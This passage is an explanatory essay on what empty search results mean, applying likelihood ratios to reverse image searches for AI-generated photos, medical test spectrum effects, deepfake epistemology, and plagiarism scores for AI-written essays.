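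The traces a genuine item should leave can change within days. Suppose half of all fakes are AI-generated, and someone posts a picture of an explosion in a city center. An hour later, search engines have indexed few copies of any genuine pictures of it. If m, the chance that a search finds a copy of a genuine picture, is 0.05, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.63 and is mildly reassuring. A week later m may be 0.7, and the same result has a ratio of 2, which points towards a fake. Goldberg reasons about news in the same way, and here the reasoning is that a genuine picture would probably have turned up elsewhere by then.

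The base rate also depends on who is checking. People tend to search for a photograph when something already seems wrong, so fakes are probably more common among the photographs they check than among all the photographs they see.

Nobody has a complete count of fakes from which to calculate g, and a worldwide count would be the wrong one to use. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that most existing deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine-learning software, are pornographic, and argues that they do little to weaken the evidence from a video of a politician giving a speech. Only convincing fakes with relevant content matter, in his view. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections*, adds that fakes must also circulate where a person gets information. Fakes stored only on servers in Antarctica matter less to someone in London than fakes on the sites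 he visits. The relevant g for a dating profile is therefore the share among fake dating profiles, which may be very different from the share among fake news pictures.

Harris also argues that fakes can do damage before anyone has made them. He imagines that a politician's opponents are about to fake a video of him using a slur when a genuine one appears. They drop the plan, so no fake exists, but viewers could easily have been fooled. Harris concludes that the important factor is the probability that convincing and relevant fakes exist. This fits the formula, where g is the probability that this item, if fake, came from a generator.

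### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical tests have the same problem when the mix of cases changes. A test may detect advanced disease easily but miss mild disease, so its detection rate depends on which patients take it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces this idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. The 2016 paper defines the likelihood ratio of a negative result as (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, where sensitivity is the detection rate and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. Replacing sensitivity with s(1 − g) and specificity with 1 − m gives the formula for an empty search.

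They describe a hypothetical doctor considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the clinic figures and a 50% chance by the population figures. The relative gap is wider for negative results, which mean about a 0.3% chance of infection by the clinic figures and 3.3% by the population figures. A doctor who relied on the clinic study would be too reassured by a negative result, because they would underestimate the chance of infection about tenfold.

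Real tests show the effect too. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Pathologists looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* under a microscope, and the study checked their results against a DNA test. They found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese patients (96.2%), but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambicans (66.3%). The same pathologists examined both sets of samples. They probably missed more infections in the Mozambicans because those patients had fewer bacteria in their stomachs. Among patients who tested positive by both methods, 20.6% of the Mozambicans had only a light infection, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese.

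Rapid Covid tests are a more familiar example. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* quotes Cochrane figures showing that they detected 94.5% of infections when samples contained a lot of virus and 40.7% when they contained less. The overall detection rate would be 89% if nine in ten infections were high-virus, but only 46% if nine in ten were low-virus. Generated fakes are an extreme version of the low-virus case, because a search for earlier copies detects none of them.

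The effect matters more to the person reading the result in some cases than in others. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied smear tests in 1,781 women. They call it a spectrum effect when sensitivity or specificity varies between groups, and a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios, and so the probabilities after the test, vary as well. As long as a search finds some copied fakes, a rise in the share of generated fakes always raises the likelihood ratio of an empty result, because it increases the probability that a fake returns nothing and doesn't change that probability for a genuine item.

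A detection rate measured on stolen photographs is therefore a poor guide to fakes in general. Someone who knows that fakes have become more common may adjust the base rate but still assume that the search catches 80% of them. With the portraits, that assumption gives 2.3% when the true figure is 9.7%. Usher-Smith and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where adjusting for how common a disease is corrects only part of the error.

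The comparison with medicine is limited because scammers, unlike bacteria, can learn about a test and change their behavior. The checks themselves can also change the mix of fakes. Suppose a dating site has 100 fake profiles, half with generated pictures and half with copied ones. The site runs its own image search and deletes the 40 copied fakes it finds. Of the 60 fakes left, 50 are generated, so g has risen from 50% to 83% before any user runs a search. The ten remaining copies are ones that a search has already missed.

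### Several empty results

A user who searches again with a different engine may therefore learn little from a second empty result. Take the private portraits once more, with 100 copied fakes and no generated ones. The first engine misses 20. Suppose 15 of those came from private accounts that no engine can reach. Another engine can then find at most the remaining five, and if it finds them all, the chance of a fake after two empty results is 1.7%, down from 2.3% after one. If the two engines missed copies independently of each other, it would be 0.5%. (These figures assume that both engines find matches for the same genuine portraits.)

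Statisticians call this *conditional dependence*: among cases that are truly alike, two tests agree more or less often than chance would predict. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if the tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which deals with tests for animals, describes a measure of how far two tests share their errors, which is 1 if they make exactly the same errors and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts. Tests that work on similar principles tend to make the same errors.

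Lunet and colleagues, for example, checked whether samples from several parts of the stomach would catch more infections in the Mozambican patients. If each of four samples caught about two thirds of infections and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 99%. The four samples together actually caught 66.7%, practically the same as one sample, perhaps because a light infection is hard to see wherever the doctor takes the sample.

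When some fakes are generated, no number of empty searches can lower the chance of a fake below a certain level, because P(empty | fake) is always at least g, the share of fakes that are generated. If half of the fake portraits are generated, one empty search lowers the chance of a fake from 10% to 6.6%. Searching every collection in the world and finding every copied fake would lower it only to 5.5%. If 90% are generated, even that search would lower it only to 9.5%.

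When two checks have overlapping gaps, an empty result from both is a weaker warning, as well as weaker reassurance. Suppose 2% of references are fabricated and each of two databases lacks 5% of the real ones. If the gaps were independent, only one real reference in 400 would be missing from both databases, and a reference missing from both would have an 89% chance of being fabricated. But two databases that take records from the same publishers probably lack many of the same small journals. If 4% of real references are missing from both, the chance that a reference missing from both is fabricated falls to 34%, only slightly above the 29% after searching one database.

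*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends following a positive screening test with a different kind of test, because repeating the same one under the same conditions may not provide an independent observation. The same advice applies to a search that finds nothing. If a reference doesn't turn up in three databases, writing to its supposed author would usually add more than trying a fourth.

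### Fallis on how much a recording tells us

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis made a similar argument about recordings themselves, saying that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to viewers. *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), an Axios article about his work, explains that people trust video partly because faking it used to take a lot of time and money.

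Fallis took his measure of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S is the case if

P(R | S) > P(R | not-S)

and it carries more information the larger the first probability is compared with the second. This is a likelihood ratio. If R is a video of a politician taking a bribe and S is the claim that he took one, deepfakes raise the chance that such a video exists although he did not.

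Harris reports that Fallis's favorite comparison was with king snakes, some of which are harmless but look like venomous coral snakes. Suppose every venomous snake in a forest has the coral snake's stripes, and so do 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Stripes then favor "venomous" by 100 to 1. If mimics spread until 200 of every 1,000 harmless snakes have stripes, the ratio drops to 5 to 1, although the coral snakes have not changed.

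An empty search result becomes less informative in the same way. Genuine portraits used to be more likely than fakes to have no earlier copies, but generated fakes now have none either. An empty result can even suggest that a picture is fake, as in the public event example, where all the generated fakes come up empty and only 30% of the genuine pictures do.

The main published objection comes from Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), who accept this reasoning but dispute how much it matters. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, they illustrate Fallis's claim with a video of a politician committing a crime. After watching it, a viewer would have put the probability of the crime at 0.9 before deepfakes, and would put it at, say, 0.5 afterwards. These probabilities alone don't show how much information the video carries, because they also depend on what the viewer believed before watching.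 If he thought the crime 50% likely, the video's likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 1, and it is no longer evidence. If he thought it 5% likely, the ratio has fallen from 171 to 19, and the video is still strong evidence.

They agree that deepfakes cause some loss of information but argue that photography, like animal signaling, has mechanisms that keep most signals honest. Senders and receivers often both want accurate pictures, as when someone advertises a flat. Cameras work largely automatically, which limits what the photographer can alter. Faking a picture takes more effort than taking one, and newspapers and scientific journals punish people who do it. Mimics also depend on people trusting the signal they copy, since nobody would bother to make deepfakes if people stopped believing videos.

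The argument that deepfakes are hard to make has become much weaker. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing skills and considerable time. Anyone can now produce a realistic picture by typing a sentence. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledged that the signal might lose its power if honest and dishonest pictures became equally easy to make. The other mechanisms are weakest where people most need a check. A romance scammer, for example, has no interest in common with his victim, uses no camera to make a generated picture, and is often hard to find and punish.

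Their other argument survives better. They point out that it can pay to trust a signal even if most instances are fake, provided that mistakes cost little. If the internet filled up with fake videos of funny cats, people could go on believing cat videos without much harm. More generally, if p is the chance that an item is fake, trusting it pays on average when

p × (loss from trusting a fake) < (1 − p) × (gain from trusting a genuine item)

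For the private portraits, an empty search used to leave a 2.3% chance of a fake, so trusting the picture was worthwhile as long as the possible loss was less than about 43 times the possible gain. When 90% of fakes are generated, that limit drops to about nine times the gain, practically the same as without a search. Trusting the picture is then still reasonable when deciding whether to answer a message, but not when deciding whether to send a stranger one's savings.

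## What does a reverse image search with no match say about a photograph?

Reverse image search became a standard test for fake profiles when scammers usually stole their pictures. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) still lists stolen photographs as common in romance scams, and searching for profile photos as a strategy that researchers often recommend. Published successes probably made the test look better than it was. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checks, found that when a fact-check mentioned a reverse image search, the search had almost always succeeded, probably because fact-checkers leave out searches that found nothing (a "file-drawer effect"). Readers therefore saw few examples of what an empty result means.

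### Faces without an original

In March 2019 a LinkedIn profile for a Katie Jones began inviting people in Washington politics to connect. She was supposedly a Russia specialist at a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Satter (2019) reported in *Experts*, an Associated Press story, that her 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state and an economist being considered for a seat on the Federal Reserve. Several specialists told Satter that a computer program had probably made her portrait. One pointed to inconsistencies around her eyes, a glow around her hair and smudges on her left cheek. Kan noted in *LinkedIn Profile With AI-Generated Pic Tried to Schmooze With DC Insiders* that such a picture is hard to catch with a reverse image search, which can often reveal that a fake account has stolen a real person's photo.

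Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at Chatham House in London, thought that if she had really worked in his field for years, "I ought to have heard of her". This is Goldberg's argument from silence, which is a good one in a small field. The think tank where she claimed to work then told the Associated Press that nobody of that name worked there, and the University of Michigan could not find the degrees she listed. A copy check on her face would probably have found nothing, but existence checks on her job and education showed that her profile was fake.

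Less than three years later, similar faces were being used to sell software. In December 2021, a "Keenan Ramsey" sent a LinkedIn sales pitch for RingCentral, a communications company, to one of two researchers at Stanford University. The portrait had an earring on only one ear, and hair that faded into the background. Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *Research note*, describe how they started from this profile and found 1,003 others like it. They followed LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" suggestions, looked through companies' lists of employees, and searched Google for firms that advertised AI personas for LinkedIn. They picked out the faces by eye. A commercial detector later checked 975 of the pictures and rated 968 of them more than 90% likely to be generated.

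The profiles were meant to find customers. A fake salesperson made the first contact, and a real one could take over if the target seemed interested. In Ramsey's case, a real RingCentral employee followed up within days. The 1,003 profiles listed at least 63 current employers, and 53 of the profiles listed New York University, which had no record of Ramsey's degree.

Goldstein and DiResta did find Ramsey's face, with a different background, on a website that offers AI-generated portraits. A search can therefore expose a generated face if it comes from a public catalogue, but a face that someone generates for a single account won't be in one.

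Current fakes are harder to catch, whether by searching or by looking. The generators behind those LinkedIn portraits always put the eyes in the same place, and the free websites that used them produced a different person each time. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference pictures and can keep five people looking the same from one image to the next. A scammer can now make a whole album of holiday and birthday pictures for an invented person, and a search on any of them may find nothing. Looking closely at a picture is a poor substitute for searching. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online test in which 165 people sorted deliberately difficult real and generated pictures and were right 54% of the time.

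A generated portrait can also show a real person. In a dating survey reported by IT Brief UK, 54% of respondents said they already used AI to edit or create pictures of themselves for their profiles, or were open to doing so. They have a reason to, because participants in *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), an experiment with 817 US adults, rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people. Like portraits of invented people, these headshots have no earlier copies for a search to find.

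### How many profiles have generated faces?

The best counts come from Twitter in 2023. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, took 254,275 accounts that had posted on June 1 of that year and used the fixed eye position to find suspects. For each picture with exactly one face, they calculated

distance = (‖L − L₀‖ + ‖R − R₀‖) / (2√2)

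where L and R are the positions of the left and right eye, on a scale from 0 to 1 in each direction, and L₀ and R₀ are the usual positions in generated faces. A distance below 0.02 caught 99.4% of a set of known fakes from Twitter. In the random sample it picked out 1,181 pictures, which two of the researchers then examined. Both considered 54 of them highly likely to be generated, and 113 at least likely. That is between 0.021% and 0.044% of the accounts.

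Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, trained a detector and ran it on nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures collected in March 2023. They found 7,723 generated faces, or 0.052%. Their figure is slightly higher partly because they left out accounts with the default picture.

Both counts are old and cover only the type of generator that was popular at the time. Yang and colleagues call theirs a lower bound. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of online deception, still quotes these two figures for the prevalence of generated profile pictures, but the true share today could be many times higher.

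Even so, someone who looks up an account at random has little reason to worry if the search finds no match. At the rate Ricker and colleagues found, 52 of every 100,000 accounts have generated faces. Suppose a search finds no match for any of those 52, but finds one for 5% of the others. About 95,000 accounts then have no match, and the chance that any one of them has a generated face is 0.055%, barely above the 0.052% before the search. If the true rate were 20 times higher, the chance would be about 1.1%.

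People rarely check accounts at random, though. If one in 20 of the strangers who write to someone about an investment has a generated face, the chance that a particular stranger's face is generated is still about one in 20 after a search finds no match. Nearly all of the suspicion comes from the stranger's offer rather than the search.

Neither count supplies g, the share of *fake* profiles that have generated faces. For that, somebody would also have to count the stolen photographs.

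The share of AI-generated images can be much higher among other kinds of pictures. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12.33% of the images in election posts on X (formerly Twitter) as AI-generated. That is about one in eight, compared with about one in 1,900 of the profile pictures that Ricker and colleagues examined. A generated image may be an obvious joke, so the 12.33% is not a count of deceptions.

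### Private portraits and public events

How often genuine pictures have a match depends on who took and published them. *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* (2024) is one of the few papers to measure this. Its first test set had 7,233 images from the BBC, the *Guardian* and two American newspapers. All had already appeared on news sites, but reverse search failed for 2,033 of them (28%). It also failed for 83 of the 100 images in the second set, which Spanish users had tweeted during elections in Barcelona.

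These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly "no match" suggests that a photograph is fake. If every fake were newly generated and had no copies, "no match" would be 3.6 times as likely for a fake as for a published news photograph (1 divided by 0.28). It would be only 1.2 times as likely for a fake as for a picture like those in the tweets. The second figure is less reliable because the sample is small and half of its posts were fake.

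Videos are even harder to trace this way. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) tested Google Lens on videos that all had an original somewhere online, submitting 16 frames from each. Google Lens found the original for 26% of them, because search engines do not reliably index the frames inside a video. Text searches for the people, places and events shown found up to 60%. Finding no match for a screenshot from a video is therefore weak evidence that no original exists online.

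A reverse image search mostly looks for the same photograph, so it may find nothing for a genuine picture that a bystander took from an unusual angle. The tweeted pictures from Barcelona often differed in this way from the ones that journalists had published. But a public event should leave other evidence. If there is an explosion in a capital city, people film the smoke from several streets, news agencies send photographers, and the fire service issues a statement. For an event with many witnesses, finding no other pictures is therefore a much stronger warning than finding no copies of the picture being checked.

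Other pictures of the same event help confirm a photograph only if they come from other people. Wu and colleagues warn that images made from the same reference pictures are weak corroboration for one another, even when they agree closely. Five views of a burning airport from one anonymous account may count as only one source's claim.

A private portrait has no such witnesses. Nobody else photographs a woman taking a selfie in her kitchen, and no agency reports it.

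### The chancellor and the file numbers

A picture that spread in the summer of 2026 falls between these two cases. It appeared to show Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Malashenko (2026) investigated it in *Fact Check* for the website Lead Stories. In July, people posted that it came from a BlackRock investor event in New York on June 17, 2014. Early versions carried a case number, A-2014-017, and a document number, D-2014-0831, which suggested an official American source.

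The numbers made an existence check possible. Malashenko searched for both on US government websites and in the Justice Department's Epstein library, which holds nearly 3.5 million pages, and found neither. A search of the library for Merz's name did return one document, which said only that he had attended an international forum in 2008. That unrelated hit shows that the search was working and could find his name.

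The other checks that found nothing vary in strength as evidence. BlackRock's press release about the event mentioned neither man, but companies seldom list their guests in them, so this is weak evidence. Merz did not join BlackRock until 2016, although he could have attended as a guest. Google News showed no credible report that the photograph was real. That is stronger evidence, because a genuine picture of a serving chancellor embracing Epstein would have been widely reported. Google's Gemini found a watermark that Google's image tools embed, which is positive evidence that AI made the picture.

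Without the watermark, the missing numbers would have been strong evidence that the picture didn't come from the Epstein files, but weaker evidence that it was fake, since anyone can stamp an invented number on a real photograph.

Genuine files can also disappear from an official library. Duke (2025), in *Fact Check*, confirmed that one such file, EFTA00000468.pdf, disappeared from the same library within about a day of its release in December 2025. It showed photographs on a desk, including one of Donald Trump with several women. A search for it there on December 20 would have found nothing, but people had already downloaded it, a news article had used the picture, and at least one independent database still had a copy. A genuine file that disappears after publication tends to leave traces like these, and Malashenko's searches found none for the supposed Merz document.

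Invented file numbers have become a pattern. Tereszcuk (2026), in *Fact Check*, reported the same combination of unmatched numbers and a watermark for a picture of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with Epstein. Reverse image search can still help with generated pictures, because the earliest copy of a widely shared fake may show where it came from. AFP's *Purported images of Bill Clinton, Stephen Hawking in Epstein files are AI-generated* used it to trace one picture to its first appearance, in a Facebook group called "Crazed AI", and the picture's maker confirmed that he had invented the file numbers.

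Weaker evidence should lead to a weaker verdict. Full Fact's *No evidence viral image of Epstein and Farage is real* (2026) examined a similar picture of the British politician Nigel Farage. It concluded that there was no evidence the image was real, and separately reported that experts thought, based on details in the picture, that AI had probably made it.

### Is "no match" a red flag?

Even after cases like these, a missing match is suspicious only for some photographs. Amirkhani and colleagues describe a red flag as a departure from what one would expect, which calls for a closer look but proves nothing. By that definition, "no match" is a red flag only where one would expect a match, as with a supposed news photograph from last year. It isn't a red flag for a new selfie, or for a picture from a private account or a small local website that search engines hardly cover.

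The rule would often be wrong. It would have flagged 28% of the published news photographs and 83% of the tweeted images in the test sets above. The program in *Retrieval Augmented Verification for Zero-Shot Detection of Multimodal Disinformation* had a related problem. It checked pictures together with their captions and tended to reject posts it could not find support for. On the Barcelona tweets, it rejected 82% of the fakes but also 52% of the genuine posts, so a fake was only about 1.6 times as likely to be rejected as a genuine post.

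Treating a missing match as a warning sign would most harm people who are careful about their privacy. Amirkhani and colleagues interviewed 24 victims of romance scams in Iran, where the law prohibits romantic relationships before marriage and many couples keep theirs secret. A genuine dater there has good reason to keep her face off the open web, so a search for her real photo could find no match.

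A scammer could also get around it easily. If a photograph is suspicious both when it appears under another name and when it appears nowhere, then only a match under the right name is reassuring. Anyone with a generated face can arrange that by opening a few accounts in that name and waiting for search engines to index them.

Published guidance has moved away from relying on the search, though not uniformly. *Digitale Verifikation*, a 2023 newsroom handbook from the German media authority Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, covers reverse photo search right after its ten golden rules and deepfakes much later, in a chapter on video. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) also puts the search first among its fact-checking strategies, saying that a match may lead to the original source or to a caption verified by a publication. This is good advice about matches,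 but it gives little help to someone who finds none.

A school handout from the Austrian Press Agency's fact-checkers, *Merkblatt zum Modul "Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) erkennen* (2026), takes another approach and tells pupils to look for mistakes inside the picture, especially in lettering, logos and accessories. A garbled sign is still worth noticing, but finding no mistakes is like finding no match, and the low scores in Pavão's test suggest that it is weak evidence that a picture is real.

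For decisions that matter, Wu and colleagues instead recommend authenticated source records and confirmation through an independent channel. For a news picture, that could mean asking the photographer for the original file. Romance scam researchers suggest meeting in person early, although Amirkhani and colleagues point out that secrecy and legal risk can make such checks difficult. If a stranger on LinkedIn claims to work at a think tank, a phone call to the think tank is enough.

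## What does a low similarity score say about who wrote a text?

A genuine student essay should have no earlier copy, so instructors who run essays through text-matching software expect it to find little. Instructors could once reasonably take comfort in a low score, because most cheating involved existing text. In 2019–20, plagiarism made up nearly two thirds of academic misconduct at UK universities, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*.

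The similarity score is the share of the essay made up of runs of words that also appear in the software's collection, whatever the reason. Turnitin's guide for instructors describes a student who pasted in a passage and scored 20%, and another who quoted several sources correctly and scored 22%. Even a student's own name can count as a match if she has handed in a paper before, unless the instructor sets the software to ignore short matches.

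### From a low score to an author

Koç University's *Interpreting Your Results* tells readers that a paper with no matching text is "likely all original writing". Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Little or nothing in the essay matches the collection.
2. If the student had copied the essay, its source would be in the collection and the wording would still be close enough to match.
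3. So she did not copy it.
4. If she did not write the essay herself, she must have copied it from an existing text.
5. So she wrote it herself.

**Premise 4 is false for generated text.** If a chatbot writes a student's essay, the software has no earlier text to find, even though the student didn't write it. The premise was never quite true, because students could always pay someone to write for them. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026), a Canadian university's notice to its staff, says the software cannot detect commissioned essays either. But a commissioned essay costs money and takes time, while a chatbot can write one in minutes.

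Premise 2 has also become weaker. It always depended on the checker's coverage of sources, and UCL warns its students that Turnitin may not find every match on the web or in books and journals. Language models now also make it easy to reword a copied text. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) ran three AI-rewritten versions of published health papers through iThenticate, the Turnitin product that many journals use. The overall scores were 26%, 19% and 14%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%. They quote Springer Nature guidance that treats 1% to 5% from one source as "in general no sign of potential plagiarism". All three papers would have passed that test, although they differed from the originals only in wording.

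The broken premise matters more when more essays are AI-generated. Turnitin (2026) announced that its AI detector had rated about 15% of essays since October 2025 as more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% in April 2023. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that the company's tools found some AI writing in half of the work they assessed. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and some instructors will have allowed students to use AI.

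Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which 160 are AI-generated and 40 are copied. The software gives a high score to 80% of the copied essays, and to 5% of the others because they contain many quotations or stock phrases.

| | Student's own | Copied | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 760 | 8 | 152 | 920 |
| High score | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 800 | 40 | 160 | 1,000 |

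A low score reduces the chance that an essay is not the student's own work only from 20% to 17.4%. Without the 160 generated essays, it would have reduced the chance from 4.8% to 1.0%. The software is equally good at finding copies in both cases, but when the generated essays are included, a low score is weak evidence that the student wrote the essay.

### Real abstracts that matched themselves

The table assumes that generated essays score about as low as honest ones. An early experiment seemed to show that generated text scores much lower than human writing. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) took 50 abstracts from recent issues of five leading medical journals, including the *Lancet* and *JAMA*. In December 2022 they gave ChatGPT each title and asked for an abstract in the journal's style. They then ran all 100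 abstracts through two checkers.

On a free website called Plagiarism Detector, the real abstracts had a median "plagiarized" score of 62.5% and the generated ones 0%. On iThenticate, the medians were 100 for the real abstracts and 27 for the generated ones. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that a text with a low score is AI-generated.

But the journals had already published the real abstracts, so the checkers were matching them with themselves. The median of 100 shows that iThenticate's collection covered these journals well. The free website typically matched less than two thirds of a published text, so finding no match there was weaker evidence than finding none with iThenticate, even for ruling out plain copying.

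The comparison is useful when someone presents a text as already published. If a stranger sends an abstract that he says appeared in last month's *Lancet*, and iThenticate matches almost none of it, he is probably wrong or lying, because the software should have found the published copy. But an unpublished essay that a student really wrote should also score low. The experiment included no new human writing, so it can't show whether an essay that scores 5% came from a student or a chatbot.

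A study of spine surgery abstracts has the same limitation. For *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, the titles of 60 published papers and had them write abstracts. Bard declined six. The mean similarity score on iThenticate was 20.7% for ChatGPT's abstracts, 32.1% for Bard's and 100% for the published ones. Bard could search the web, which may explain some of the difference between the two chatbots.

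Kim and colleagues counted a score of 15% or more as plagiarism. By that rule, 45 of ChatGPT's 60 abstracts and 51 of Bard's 54 were plagiarized, or 96 of 114 (84.2%) in total. (The paper's text gives the total as 106, which fits neither the two counts nor the percentage.) They concluded that most AI-generated abstracts were unethical, partly because of this rate. But every published abstract would also count as plagiarism under this rule, and nobody measured how often a surgeon's new, honest abstract would. Abstracts in one specialty share many standard phrases, so some honest ones might well score above 15%.

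Even so, these scores mean that generated text sometimes has matches. The number probably depends on the task and the collection searched. Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, gave a ChatGPT-based program the full text of 30 papers without their abstracts and asked it to write new ones. They compared each new abstract only with the original, and the average overlap was between 2.1% and 4.4%, depending on the format. The program took its content from other people's papers, but its abstracts shared very little wording with the originals.

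### Essays and real examinations

A fairer test would compare generated essays with new human ones. Hussaini, Astley and colleagues (2026) compared one such pair in *Can I Do Better Than AI*. A third-year medical student at the University of Manchester spent seven and a half hours on a review of breast cancer prevention. ChatGPT-4o wrote one from the same essay plan in 15 minutes, with 12 prompts. On Turnitin, the student's review scored 26% and the chatbot's scored 46%.

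The experiments with published abstracts found the opposite. One pair of reviews can't establish a rule, and the generated review also cited 42 works to the student's 25, which would raise its score if the software counted the reference lists. But the result is a good reason not to treat a very low score as a sign of AI, since anyone who did so here would have accused the student.

Exam markers see more than a similarity score, but that may not help them much in judging who wrote a text. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 and used them to hand in 63 psychology exam submissions written by GPT-4, practically unedited. Real students handed in another 1,134. The markers, who didn't know about the test, flagged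 only four of the 63 for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. On average, the generated work scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work.

The university's system for essay exams gave markers a similarity score, but its system for short-answer exams did not. All four flagged submissions were short-answer papers. The markers flagged none of the 17 generated essays, even though they had a similarity score for each.

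Seventeen essays are too few to show that the scores made markers less suspicious. If markers normally caught one generated essay in ten, they would still miss all 17 about one time in six. But the result is evidence against the idea that a similarity score reliably exposes generated work. When markers did suspect AI, they mentioned answers that seemed too good to be true, obscure literature from outside the course and references that did not seem to exist.

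Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate is probably higher than the rate for real cheating, since a student would likely edit the chatbot's answer. People who know what to look for may do better. Gao and colleagues told four reviewers that some of the abstracts they were given were generated. The reviewers identified 68% of the generated abstracts but also wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones.

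### What institutions say about a low score

Much of the official guidance has never presented a low similarity score as proof of authorship. Turnitin says that no score is "acceptable" or "perfect" in itself. The University of Reading tells staff that even a paper scoring 1% could be plagiarized. It adds that a paper with no matches may have no references and few direct quotations, which is not necessarily a problem.

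These warnings are mostly about copying that the software misses. The University of Westminster goes further in explaining why it will retire Turnitin's marking tool in July 2027. It says AI produces text that matches no earlier source, which makes similarity checking "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk". Some AI text does match earlier sources, as the scores of 27% and 46% above show, but the university's conclusion about authorship is right. It will rely mainly on the design of its assessments. It also offers students a program that reports on how they wrote a piece of work, which gives positive evidence of authorship that a similarity score can't provide.

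Turnitin itself now treats authorship as a separate question. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*, the percentage from its AI detector is "different from and independent of the similarity score". An instructor who sees 0% therefore needs to know which of the two numbers it is. (Such detectors make mistakes of their own.)

Several British universities are leaving Turnitin, though not always because of the similarity score's limits. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, reports that Newcastle and Southampton were worried about the company using student work for AI purposes. Turnitin replied that it trains a classifier to recognize AI writing but does not train a generative model. UCL gave a similar reason for phasing out the company's marking tool, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL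 rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). These decisions are so far weak evidence that universities have stopped trusting similarity scores.

### Why keep the check?

Some institutions that doubt AI detection still want similarity checks. Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties* reports that the University of the Free State in South Africa decided to switch off Turnitin's AI detector but keep the similarity tools. Westminster will also keep checking for similarity, with a different product.

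The best reason to keep using similarity checks is that students still copy. The Guardian found that UK universities confirmed 15.2 cases of traditional plagiarism per 1,000 students in 2023–24, down from 19, while confirmed AI cases rose from 1.6 to 5.1. Early figures for the following year suggested a further fall in plagiarism, to about 8.5. Confirmed cases are a poor guide to how students cheat, because copying is much easier to prove than AI use. But that is also an advantage of the check, since an instructor can show the student the essay next to its source.

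In the illustration above, a low score still cuts the chance that an essay is copied, from 4% to 0.9%. If the university dropped the check because most cheating now involves AI, students could paste in web pages again with little risk of being caught.

The check can also catch copying by a model. If a chatbot reproduces a passage from a website and a student hands it in, the software can match it. It may also match nearly identical generated answers from two students, as long as the university adds their papers to the collection. Scarfe and colleagues limited the number of fake submissions partly because unedited answers from the same model might resemble one another.

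A low score can also be out of date. In an example from Turnitin's guide, Eric hands in his classmate Jane's paper before she does. He scores 25%, because her paper is not yet in the collection. Jane submits her own work a few days later and scores 100%. If the instructor runs the check again after the deadline, it will reveal the match, but the instructor will still have to find out which of them wrote the paper.

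## What does it mean when a cited source cannot be found?

A search for earlier copies of an honest essay should find nothing, but the sources the essay cites should exist. When a search for one of them finds nothing, the reader has to decide whether the search missed it or the source never existed. In 2023, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in New York, assumed his search had missed a case he had cited, and a federal judge sanctioned him for continuing to rely on it.

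### *Mata v. Avianca*

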